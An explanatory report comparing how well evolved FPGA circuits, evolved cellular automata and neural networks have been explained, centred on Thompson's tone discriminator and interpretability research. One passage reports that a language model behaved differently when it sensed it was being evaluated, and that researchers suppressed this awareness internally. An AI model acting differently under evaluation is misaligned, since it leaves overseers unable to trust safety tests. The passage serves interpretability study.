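# Does opacity grow with system size? From evolved circuits of a hundred components to networks of billions of parameters

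## The question, the systems compared, and what counts as understanding

Engineers usually understand a machine because they designed it. But evolved electronic circuits and the neural networks behind today's language models come from a computer program that repeatedly alters a candidate design, guided by a score, until the result does its job. Nobody writes down how the finished system works, so anyone who wants to know has to find out afterwards. The opacity of such a system is how far our understanding of it falls short of a stated standard, or how much work it takes to meet that standard.

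Two facts seem to conflict with the natural expectation that opacity grows with system size. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit, produced by artificial evolution on a hundred cells of a chip, that could tell a low tone from a high one. Later analysis explained much of this circuit but not the core of its timing. Large language models are millions of times bigger, yet researchers have worked out some of the mechanisms inside them. A mechanism here means the parts that produce one behaviour, together with an account of how they produce it. Whether the two facts really conflict with that expectation depends on what "explained" means in each case and on which property of a system makes it hard to explain.

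### The systems

Artificial evolution produces designs by variation and selection. The experimenter encodes each candidate as a string of symbols, builds or simulates it, and gives it a fitness score for how well it performs. A program then creates the next generation by splicing together pieces of the high-scoring strings and changing a few symbols at random, and it scores the offspring in the same way. Thompson started from fifty random strings of 1,800 bits and tested every candidate on the physical chip. The score depended only on the circuit's output. The procedure did not favour layouts that a person could follow, and it did not limit feedback between parts of the circuit.

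The chip was a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, whose internal wiring a user can change by writing to its memory. This model has a 64 by 64 grid of cells, and the experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of it. Each cell is linked to its four neighbours and contains a function unit that can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR, and a few functions of three. In the memory, 18 configuration bits per cell select the function, the source of each input, and the signal that leaves on each side. Engineers normally set these bits so that the cells act as logic gates, switching between 0 and 1. But each gate is made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, and an evolved circuit may depend on those voltages.

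A neural network is a function built from many copies of one simple step. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, the ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and most of them are weights on connections. Training starts from random parameter values, then repeatedly measures the network's error on examples and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

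In the smallest networks one can count the parameters by hand. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, includes networks that read $n$ numbers one at a time and then report the position of the second-largest. Such a network has $d$ neurons, and after each number $x_t$ it updates their values $h_t$ by the rule

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t\right).$$

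The matrix $W^{hh}$, which connects the neurons to one another, has $d^2$ parameters, and $W^{hi}$, which brings in the new number, has $d$. A last matrix, with $nd$ parameters, turns the final neuron values into $n$ scores, one per position. With $d = 16$ neurons and $n = 10$ numbers, the total is 256 + 16 + 160 = 432 parameters, more than half of them in $W^{hh}$.

A transformer is the kind of network behind most current language models. Text enters as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum, which in shortened notation is

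$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right).$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoded text, $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a block of ordinary neurons in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of that layer's attention heads. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give to the tokens it can draw on, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to that token's stream. Heads therefore move information between positions, while the MLP blocks mostly transform what is already at one position. Because the outputs are added together, an investigator can examine what a single head contributes to the total. The contributions are only partly separable, however, because each layer takes the earlier sum as its input, so changing one term alters the terms after it.

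Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computation. Barez and colleagues require such work to deal with the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also require that an explanation be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could show it to be wrong. The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the investigator switches off a part of the network, or fixes it at a constant value, and looks at what the network loses. Thompson did much the same to his chip in 1996, clamping cells to constant values to find out which ones mattered. In a network, the parts may be heads, neurons or features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally. Researchers often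 draw a mechanism as a graph and call the graph a circuit, which in this use does not mean an electronic circuit.

### One scale in bits

This report compares the systems' sizes by counting the bits needed to record everything that evolution or training could set. The totals below are the report's own calculations, based on 32 bits per parameter for small networks and 16 for large ones.

| System | Adjustable items | Bits per item | Total bits |
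|---|---|---|---|
| 32-parameter network from *AlgZoo* | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Evolved circuit | 1,800 | 1 | 1,800 |
| 432-parameter network from *AlgZoo* | 432 | 32 | 13,824 |
| Transformer with one billion parameters | 1,000,000,000 | 16 | 16,000,000,000 |

The larger of the two small networks is less than eight times the size of the evolved circuit. The transformer is almost nine million times the circuit's size, and a billion parameters is small for a language model.

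The scale is crude and can mislead at its lower end, partly because a system's size in bits depends on the number format. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Let's Visit the Zoo* (2025) describes a common practice in which developers publish a model at 32 bits per weight and then convert it to 8 bits or fewer to run it on a small device, with some systems going down to 4. At 4 bits per weight, the 432-parameter network would take up 1,728 bits, less than the evolved circuit, though it might no longer find the second-largest number. A factor of eight makes no difference to a comparison with a language model, but it can reverse the order of two small systems.

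Bits also differ in how much they matter. Flipping one configuration bit can rewire the circuit by changing which neighbour a cell takes its input from, whereas flipping the last bit of a 32-bit weight changes that weight by about one part in ten million. Many bits have no effect. In the evolved circuit, 68 of the 100 cells could be held at constant values without harming the output. Surprise accounting measures an explanation by adding what it assumes to what it leaves unexplained. By this measure, ARC explained a ten-parameter network in about 40 bits, though its parameters take up 320 bits at full precision.

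The 1,800 bits do not fully determine what the evolved circuit does, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. When Thompson loaded the same bits into a different region of the same chip, the circuit's score fell by about 7%, and heating or cooling the chip shifted the frequency at which the output changed over. A network's parameters come much closer to determining its behaviour, because the same weights on another computer compute the same function up to rounding. A complete description of the evolved circuit would also have to include facts about a particular piece of silicon, so the circuit's size on this scale is above 1,800 bits by an unknown amount.

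### Three standards of understanding

People can mean different things when they say they understand a system. The least demanding meaning is that they can answer one practical question about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, behaved differently when there were signs that it was being evaluated, which made its safety tests hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness and suppressed it to observe how the model behaved without it. They could do this without knowing how the model recognises a test. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, used this case to explain why his team at Google DeepMind had moved from complete reverse-engineering to questions whose answers researchers can check on current models.

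A local explanation must go further and account for one behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. Investigators usually assemble queries that all exercise one capability, such as comparing two numbers or working out who receives the object in a sentence about giving. They then look for a minimal set of heads and blocks that reproduces the model's performance on those queries, and try to say what each of them does. The resulting claim depends on which queries were chosen. An explanation can fit them well and still miss other routes by which the network reaches the same answer, and Barez and colleagues list this incompleteness among the method's main limitations.

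A full explanation derives the system's whole performance from its structure and leaves nothing important unexplained. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the pursuit of such explanations for neural networks. ARC has made this vague goal more exact by treating an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the network's accuracy from its weights instead of measuring it on samples. Bad mechanistic estimates are easy to produce. Without looking inside a network that must pick one of ten positions, one would estimate that it is right 10% of the time. The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so that estimate leaves almost everything unexplained. A good estimate would come close to 95.3% by reasoning about the weights, without assuming more than it explains. Even this standard depends on the choice of inputs, since the accuracy is an average over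 random numbers from a bell curve, and an explanation of the average could leave out what the network does in rare cases.

A short program shows how much these standards can differ. It takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. All of its code is visible and would fit into far fewer than 1,800 bits. Someone who wants to know whether the program stops when started from 27 can run it and see that it does, after 111 steps. For some inputs there is also a local explanation. Starting from 64, the program simply halves the number six times, and the same reasoning covers every power of two. A full explanation would prove from the rules that the program stops from every starting number. For decades mathematicians could answer the practical question for any number they tried, but they had no such proof.

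Distinguishing these standards removes some of the conflict between the two opening facts. The claim that nobody fully explained the evolved circuit applies the most demanding standard. The successes inside language models are mostly local explanations, and nobody has fully explained any large language model. Judged by the same standard, the evolved circuit may well be better understood than a large language model. But the difficulty of fully explaining even such small systems remains. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands its 32-parameter network, but reports that it has failed to reach the same understanding of its 432-parameter network after substantial effort.

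### Hard mechanisms and many mechanisms

"Hard to understand" conflates the effort needed to understand one mechanism with the number of mechanisms. A printed telephone directory holds thousands of times more bits than the evolved circuit and would take weeks to read, but no entry is difficult. The three-rule program is the opposite case, small but difficult.

How fast the work of explaining a system grows with its number of mechanisms depends on whether they can be explained separately. Suppose a system contains $N$ mechanisms and each takes an effort $c$ to explain. If an investigator can take them one at a time, the total work is $Nc$, so doubling the number of mechanisms doubles the work, and more people or computers can share it. If the investigator must also check how each mechanism affects every other, there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs to examine, which is 45 for ten mechanisms and 499,500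 for a thousand.

For large language models, $N$ is a problem. A 2023 essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, pointed out that these models contain millions of neurons and probably store many more features than neurons, which is called superposition. Software already does part of the work of interpreting them. In a survey, Barez and colleagues describe pipelines in which a sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into millions of candidate features, a language model writes a description of each, and another checks whether the description predicts when the feature is active. They also warn that a systematic error in the model that writes the descriptions will affect all of them.

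Automation of this kind helps with $N$, but it is less clear that it helps with $c$, and there are reasons to think $c$ is what limits the field. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a forum post about a call for research proposals, argues that computing power is an unlikely bottleneck, because if it were, interpretability would be among the easier parts of machine learning and progress would be very fast. The post finds very few cases of deep understanding outside low-level vision, and recommends that researchers go further on small examples before they worry about scale. The 432-parameter network gives this some support, since it has only 16 neurons and cannot contain very many mechanisms, yet it still has not been understood.

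The total work of understanding a system can therefore grow with its size even if the work per mechanism does not. A large model might contain very many mechanisms, most of them no harder to understand than those of a small network.

### Three candidate causes

Parameter count is the obvious candidate for what makes a system opaque, and the nearest equivalent in an evolved circuit is the number of configuration bits. Another candidate is entanglement, the degree to which a part's role depends on many other parts, so that nobody can understand the parts one at a time. The third is complexity, of either the task or the solution. Task complexity is the length of the shortest procedure that performs the task well, while solution complexity is the length of the shortest accurate description of how a particular system performs it.

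These quantities constrain one another. An accurate description of a system that performs a task well is itself a procedure for performing that task, so solution complexity cannot be lower than task complexity. It can be much higher if training has found a roundabout method. For a digital network, solution complexity also has an upper limit, because one can always describe the network by listing its weights and the rule for using them. For the 432-parameter network, the limit is 13,824 bits plus a few lines for the rule. This limits how long a small network's solution can be, but a large network may still have a short one. The limit does not apply to the evolved circuit, because a list of its configuration bits leaves out the physics. A short description also does not guarantee an easy explanation, as the three-rule program shows.

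The candidates disagree about which systems should be hard:

| If opacity comes from | Evolved circuit | 432-parameter network | Large transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Easy, and easier than the network | Easy | Far harder than either |
| Entanglement | Hard, if unrestricted feedback ties the cells together | Hard where neurons connect densely, easy where a few stand apart | Easy for any mechanism that stands apart, whatever the size of the model |
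| Task complexity | Easy for a circuit with a clock, less clearly so without one | Easy | Hard as a whole, easy for simple behaviours |
| Solution complexity | Hard, if the circuit's method is intricate or relies on the physics of the chip | Hard, if training found a roundabout method | Easy wherever the model uses a short method, even for a task that looks difficult |

The entry about the clock matters because the shortest procedure for a task depends on what the procedure may use. Telling two tones apart is trivial for a circuit that can time the input, but the evolved circuit had no clock or timing components. It had only cells that respond within a few nanoseconds, while the signal's period is about a hundred thousand times longer.

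Parameter count and entanglement differ most in what they predict as networks grow. Another forum post, *the case for radical optimism about interpretability*, suggests that larger or more robust networks tend to be more interpretable. The idea is that a network with spare room need not pack its features so tightly. If so, the effort per mechanism should fall with size, which is the reverse of what parameter count predicts. This is a conjecture, and it could be wrong because a larger network may use the extra room to store more features and pack them as tightly as before.

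Evidence that seems to favour one candidate often fits another as well. ARC's success at 32 parameters and failure at 432 could reflect size, but the larger network also reads ten numbers where the smaller reads three, and has 256 connections between neurons where the smaller has 16, so entanglement and solution complexity may have risen too. Task complexity fits the result least well, since a program that finds the second-largest of ten numbers is hardly longer than one that does it for three. *AlgZoo* allows a cleaner comparison, with both size and task fixed, because it includes several networks of the same 432-parameter design that differ in the random seed used for training. If researchers could explain one of these networks but not the others, neither parameter count nor task complexity could be the reason.

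## Evolved circuits: what was explained and what was not

The behaviour of Thompson's circuit depended partly on the physics of the chip, which the configuration bits do not represent. Three years after he described the experiment, he and Paul Layzell, a colleague at the University of Sussex, published an analysis that explained all but one step of the circuit's operation.

### Two tones and no clock

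Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its output had to be 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A square wave alternates between a high and a low voltage and spends equal time at each, so the 1 kHz wave stays high for 500 microseconds at a time and the 10 kHz wave for 50. A circuit can measure that time by counting the ticks of a clock or by letting a capacitor charge through a resistor, but Thompson's circuit had none of these parts. Many people doubted that a hundred fast cells could do this without them.

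To score a candidate, the equipment played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, and an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. If $i_t$ is the integrator's reading for burst $t$, $S_1$ the set of 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the set of 10 kHz bursts, then

$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|.$$

The score therefore rises with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, and because it uses the absolute value, either tone can go with the high voltage. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ differ by less than 1%. Thompson tuned them so that a circuit that just copied its input would score zero, because the search got stuck on such circuits when both constants were 1. Earlier attempts failed altogether when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below the threshold between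 0 and 1.

The best member of each generation passed unchanged into the next, and offspring filled the other 49 places, each with an average of 2.7 of its 1,800 bits mutated. The best of the initial random strings held the output at 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one. Thompson remarked that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2,800 the output had reversed, to low for the slow tone and high for the fast one, and the last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. He let the run continue, saw no further change, and arbitrarily took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The experiment took two to three weeks, most of it spent on tests of five seconds each.

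The final circuit also responded in an orderly way to tones in between. At the chip's normal temperature of about 31°C, the output stayed at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. Between these limits it pulsed, spending more time at 0 as the frequency fell.

### Thirty-two cells, some of them unconnected

To find out which parts the circuit needed, Thompson first traced every path of wires and function units that led to the output. About half the cells and wires lay on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness in a longer test than the one used during evolution. If the fitness dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another.

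The search could miss small effects that add up, a weakness that matters for any study by ablation. Clamping a single cell in the top-left corner often lowered the fitness by too little for the program to detect, but clamping all such cells caused a quite noticeable loss. Thompson had to test these cells by watching an oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. He ended with 32 cells that he could not clamp without harming performance.

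A few of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Thompson shaded them grey on his diagram, and they became the most famous feature of the experiment. Clamping one in the top-left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping another, at the bottom right, crippled the circuit even though the cell's function output was not connected to anything. Two working connections ran through that cell. In 1996 Thompson could only suggest that the grey cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

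### Following one pulse through the circuit

As a deliberate simplification, Thompson and Layzell first treated every remaining cell as an ordinary logic gate and drew the corresponding logic diagram. The diagram had three parts, which they labelled A, B and C, and several feedback loops, in which a gate's output travels back round to its own input. Digital designers avoid free-running loops like these because the gates may never settle. A purely logical description of the circuit was therefore unlikely to be complete, but it explained what happens during half of every cycle.

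The explanation relies on the fact that a single input can fix the output of gates such as AND and OR, whatever the other input does. A 0 on either input of an AND gate makes the output 0, and a 1 on either input of an OR gate makes the output 1. When the circuit's input goes high, it fixes the output of one gate in this way, that gate fixes the next, and the cascade breaks every feedback loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, every gate in both parts settles to a fixed value, which it keeps until the input goes low again.

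Part C holds the output. Its main component is a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two inputs. While part B is at rest, the multiplexer selects its own output, which returns unchanged after about 9 nanoseconds. This loop can oscillate briefly, but it is most stable when it keeps its current value. It therefore works as a simple memory for the circuit's latest answer.

That answer changes only immediately after the input falls. Thompson and Layzell showed this by replacing the continuous tones with single pulses, which had never been used during evolution. A short pulse set the output high, further short pulses left it there, and one long pulse set it low again. The output reached each new value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds was enough.

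Parts A and B settle within 20 nanoseconds. A short pulse lasts 2,500 times as long as that, and a long one 25,000 times. At the end of either pulse, the gates in A and B hold the same logic values. Yet 200 nanoseconds later the output depends on how long the pulse was, so something on the chip other than those logic values must differ between the two cases.

### The search for the missing memory

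Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in the circuit during a pulse, which could have explained its behaviour, and found none. They measured its power consumption, which rises when voltages on the chip change, and found that it dropped to its idle level during a pulse. They also routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. This sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour, because a probe adds an electrical load, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling the pulses apart, and saw no activity during a pulse. To check for blips too short to reach the pin, they built a detector out of two cells on the chip, and it detected none.

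They next tried to reproduce the circuit in a computer simulation, varying the delays between gates and the parasitic capacitances (small amounts of charge stored unintentionally between neighbouring conductors). The simulation confirmed that the circuit settles within tens of nanoseconds, but the simulated circuit never told the tones apart. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying how the original chip implements its gates and roughly matching the relative delays, but this version did not work either.

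The most informative evidence came from the circuit's ancestry. Thompson and Layzell traced the evolutionary run back to the first circuit that responded to frequency at all. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had made only changes such as switching the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. Such changes alter the connections between wires on the chip but don't affect the logic.

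Part A of the final circuit oscillates in a similar way when the input falls and releases the loops. The first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differ according to the length of the pulse, and parts B and C turn this difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell reproduced that conversion in simulation and understood it well. It depends on precise delays in the signals travelling from A to B and C. This also explains why the grey cells matter, since they all lie on or next to the route of these signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

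They could not say how the length of the pulse sets part A's starting condition. They tentatively guessed that some parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They had ruled out circuit activity, heat from the chip's own operation, and metastability, in which a gate lingers between 0 and 1.

Thompson's earlier measurements suggest the timescale of the unknown effect. A 4.5 kHz tone stays high for about 111 microseconds at a time, and a 1.6 kHz tone for about 312. Since the output depends on the length of the high pulse, the effect must change appreciably somewhere between these two durations. If the effect were a charge leaking away exponentially with a time constant of 200 microseconds (chosen only for illustration), $e^{-50/200} \approx 78\%$ of the charge would remain after a 50-microsecond pulse, but only $e^{-500/200} \approx 8\%$ after a 500-microsecond pulse.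 A difference of that size could plausibly start the oscillation in two different ways. But nobody had measured such a charge, and the calculation shows only that an effect of this kind could fit the measurements.

### What the analysis settled

The table sets out how much of the circuit's operation Thompson and Layzell had explained by 1999.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why do parts A and B come to rest when the input goes high? | A cascade of forced gates breaks all their feedback loops within 20 nanoseconds |
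| What keeps the output steady between decisions? | The loop in part C, which holds its value |
| How does the oscillation in A become a steady output? | Through B and C, in a way that simulation reproduces |
| Why do unconnected cells matter? | They alter the delays of signals passing through or beside them |
| Is the circuit likely to go wrong after running normally for a long time? | Very unlikely, since every high half-cycle resets the logic |
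| How does the length of the pulse determine A's starting condition? | Unknown, possibly a slowly changing charge |

For an engineer, the most important question may be whether the circuit will keep working over long runs. Even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then suddenly switch to another pattern, which a test lasting seconds would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the evolved circuit measures time, but they could still argue that it is very unlikely to switch in this way, because its feedback loops reset whenever the input goes high. This argument applies only to the logic values. The unknown effect evidently survives the reset, since otherwise the length of the pulse could not influence the output. The reset also offers no protection against ageing or overheating of the chip, either of which could change the circuit's behaviour.

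The analysis also bears on whether evolved systems have parts with separate jobs. Thompson wrote in his original paper that human designers break a system into pieces they can understand individually, restrict how the pieces interact, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. The resulting system has a functional decomposition, meaning that each piece has an identifiable purpose. Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may lack one, and that "understanding" in the usual sense may then be the wrong goal. They proposed narrower questions, such as whether the system's behaviour will stay the same over long periods.

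Some evolved circuits fit the warning. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a loudspeaker filter by John Koza that sends low notes to one speaker and high notes to another. The standard design uses two independent filters, but Koza's evolved version has many connections between the two sides. The tone discriminator is a less clear case. Thompson and Layzell assigned roles to its parts: A oscillates, B and C perform the conversion, and C stores the answer. But for a short time after each pulse, the loop in C interacts with the dynamics of A and B, so this division of roles is only approximate. The circuit was still more separable than its tangled wiring suggested, largely because a high input cuts the feedback.

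### Does nobody know how it works?

The circuit has become a standard example of a machine that works for reasons nobody knows. In January 1998, Layzell correctly wrote that the discriminator's operation was not known precisely. By late 1999 this was true of only one step, but retellings still repeat the earlier account. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, an item in an electronics magazine, emphasizes cells that look unnecessary yet influence the circuit indirectly, but it leaves out the fairly ordinary explanation, which was signal delays.

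The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range to which the population had been exposed during evolution. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, goes beyond the evidence in claiming that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. Thompson also heated the chip to 43°C and cooled it to 23.5°C. At each extreme, the output for one of the two tones pulsed to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. The 2018 paper also attributes the circuit's success to manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. This claim has more support, since the circuit performed worse on a second chip of the same model. Even so, when Thompson moved the final population to another region of the first chip, one of its members scored within 0.1% of perfect there, and a hundred more generations restored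 perfect performance.

In *Evolutionary Approach to the Implementation Problem*, Sekanina (2005) holds that we generally do not understand how and why an evolved system performs its computation, and concludes that we cannot classify such systems as computing mechanisms. The tone discriminator only partly supports this view, because we know how the circuit converts the stored pulse length into an answer, though not how the chip stores it. By the standards set out earlier, Thompson and Layzell answered an important practical question and explained most, but not all, of the mechanism.

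### Too many parts, or an unmeasured property?

The number of parts is a poor explanation for what remained unknown. Thompson and Layzell had reduced the circuit to 32 cells, diagrammed their logic, and accounted for the difficult interactions among them. They had yet to explain a single quantity, which differs between a long pulse and a short one although the gates in A and B hold the same values. A way to measure small charges inside the chip without disturbing them might have revealed this quantity, but having fewer cells to study would not have.

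An earlier experiment by Thompson comes close to a controlled comparison. He evolved an oscillator in a computer simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about one nanosecond. The finished circuit produced a 4 kHz signal, whose period of 0.25 milliseconds is about 250,000 times longer than the delay of a gate. The gap between fast parts and slow behaviour was therefore of the same order as in the tone discriminator, and the number of cells available was the same. Yet Layzell reports a complete-sounding explanation. The circuit contained two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, and combining them gave a beat, a slow rise and fall at the difference between the two frequencies:

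$$f_{\text{beat}} = |f_1 - f_2|.$$

Two oscillations near 100 MHz, for instance, would need to differ by one part in 25,000 to produce a beat of 4 kHz.

The oscillator is easier to analyse because it exists only in a simulation. Layzell points out that the physical properties in a simulation are accurately known, and that most simulation software lets the user view the waveform at any point in the circuit. On a real chip, test equipment cannot reach the individual elements. He designed his motherboard partly so that researchers could probe the components of evolved circuits directly.

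The comparison is imperfect because an oscillator has no input to classify and so performs a simpler task. But this difference does not account for the gap, because Thompson and Layzell understood the part of the discriminator that makes the classification, the conversion in B and C. They did not understand the physical memory that the conversion relies on. Another possible objection is that their simulation failed because the circuit is too sensitive to its exact delays, in which case the cause would be complex interactions with no unknown effect involved. They varied the delays extensively without success, which makes this explanation less likely but does not exclude it. Stronger evidence against it is that the ancestor and its predecessor have identical logic diagrams, so the feedback loops had not changed when the circuit first began to respond to frequency.

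This makes the evolved circuit weak evidence about neural networks. A researcher can record a network's weights and intermediate values exactly, as often as necessary, without disturbing the network. If it is still hard to understand, the reason cannot be a hidden physical property.

### Repeating the experiment on modern chips

For about two decades, hardly anyone could follow up Thompson's work on similar hardware. Xilinx discontinued the chip soon after his experiments, and makers of later chips stopped documenting which bit controls what. Engineers then reverse-engineered this information for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter used it to evolve circuits without a clock on a block of 96 cells, close to the hundred that Thompson used (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021).

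They first checked how much nominally identical chips differ. They designed by hand a ring of cells that passes a signal around, and loaded the same configuration onto four chips in the same room. The rings ran at frequencies from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. Since the ring was not evolved, differences of this size come from the hardware, and any circuit whose timing depends on them will behave differently on another chip.

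The evolved circuits were more fragile than the hand-made rings. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator that came within about 100 Hz of its target frequency. They then loaded it onto three other chips. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at roughly 30 kHz, a very different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero. Normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. These results confirm that evolution on real hardware can produce circuits that depend on one particular chip and its temperature. They do not identify the physical effects responsible, and Whitley and colleagues say a theoretical understanding is still lacking.

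Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan were still working on the tone discriminator in 2021. They reported success in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), where they mapped Thompson's chip onto an iCE40 and evolved a circuit for the same task. Their set-up can reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often per second as earlier approaches. This speed could help with the unexplained step, because researchers could evolve many discriminators on many chips and examine the first ancestor in each run that responds to frequency. They could then see whether the decisive mutation usually leaves the logic unchanged, which would suggest that evolution often uses slow physical effects, or usually changes it, which would suggest that Thompson's circuit was unusual.

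### Evolved rules explained through particles

Evolution can also take place entirely inside a computer, where no hidden physical property can affect the result. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update at once by the same rule. In the automata that James Crutchfield and Melanie Mitchell studied, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of three neighbours on each side. These seven cells can hold $2^7 = 128$ patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 bits, one new value for each pattern. The rule and the starting row determine every later row.

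One task was to determine whether a row contains more 1s or more 0s. Every cell should end up at 1 if the 1s are in the majority, and at 0 otherwise. A central counter would do this easily, but each cell in the automaton receives input from only six neighbours, so information about distant parts of the row must travel from neighbour to neighbour. Someone who reads the 128 bits of a successful rule learns what each cell does next, but almost nothing about how the row reaches the right answer.

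*The evolution of emergent computation* (Crutchfield and Mitchell, 1995) explained the successful rules by describing them at a higher level. When the successive states of the row are printed one below another, large areas of the picture fill with simple repeating patterns, such as solid 0s, solid 1s or a checkerboard. The borders between these areas move sideways at constant speeds, and the analysis treats them as particles. Each particle carries information about the areas on either side of it. When two particles meet, they vanish or turn into others, always in the same way, so a collision works as a logical step.

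In one kind of evolved strategy, this amounts to comparing the lengths of neighbouring blocks. At one end of a block of 1s, the border with the neighbouring 0s is stationary. At the other end, a checkerboard opens up and spreads at the same speed into the 1s and the 0s. The checkerboard crosses the shorter block first and hits the stationary border at that block's far end, eliminating the block. The longer block then takes over the area. Many such local comparisons usually, though not always, lead the whole row to the majority value.

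Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1996), in *Embedded particle computation in evolved cellular automata*, tested whether the particles help explain how the automata perform the task or are only an attractive way of describing the pictures. They built models that contain only the particles and compared their performance with that of the original automata. The results generally agreed closely. This is a demanding test, because a model that left out something important would have tended to have a different success rate from the automaton. The agreement was not perfect, so the particles capture most, but not all, of what makes a rule successful.

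The explanation required a technique for finding the repeating areas and the particles between them, and a catalogue of what happens when particles collide. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das apply the same framework to strategies produced by a genetic algorithm in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. Sekanina's general claim fails here, because people understand how these evolved systems compute. They are also much smaller than the tone discriminator, with 128 bits against 1,800, so the result is consistent with the view that size causes opacity. The variation among runs is harder to explain by size. Every rule had 128 bits and the task was the same, but most runs produced fairly unsophisticated strategies and only some produced the elaborate ones that rely on particles.

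### An evolved agent explained through its dynamics

In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer studied a simulated agent whose small neural network evolved under a genetic algorithm. Its task is to move left and right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The agent's movement changes what its sensors receive, so the network's input depends partly on its earlier output.

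This loop makes it difficult to explain the network in isolation. One cannot simply list what each neuron does with a circle and with a diamond, because the two objects soon lead the agent to different positions, from which it receives different inputs. Beer used dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's state changes over time. The method treats the values of all the neurons, the agent's position and the object's position as the coordinates of a single point. In the simplest notation, if $s$ is the state of the network, $e$ the state of the body and the object, and a dot stands for the rate of change, then

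$$\dot{s} = f(s, e), \qquad \dot{e} = g(e, s).$$

The difficulty is that each equation contains both variables. An explanation describes the path of the combined point, the states it tends towards, and the moment when the path for a circle separates from the path for a diamond.

An account of this type can be detailed and accurate without assigning a job to each part. Beer ends with questions that an engineer would probably have asked first, such as whether the agent contains a circle detector or a diamond detector, and whether it uses internal representations in any meaningful sense. He wanted to show that researchers can investigate such questions within his framework, and he did not try to settle them. In a commentary on the paper, *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark called the work a "tour de force" and a concrete sample of the understanding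 that supporters of the dynamical approach can realistically hope for. He also noted that catching one shape and avoiding another seems, on the surface, well suited to a traditional breakdown into sub-problems.

The agent and the automata show that unguided search does not by itself make a small system impossible to explain. They are weaker evidence about how often explanation succeeds, because researchers chose these systems partly for study and failed analyses are less likely to be published. Whether a system counts as explained can also depend on the kind of explanation one accepts. Beer describes how the whole agent changes over time, but finding out which neurons recognise a circle would require further analysis, which might show that no particular group does.

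## Small trained networks: some explained, some not

A neural network on a computer has nothing like the unmeasured charge that Thompson and Layzell suspected in their chip, so if a small network is hard to explain, the computation itself must be the reason.

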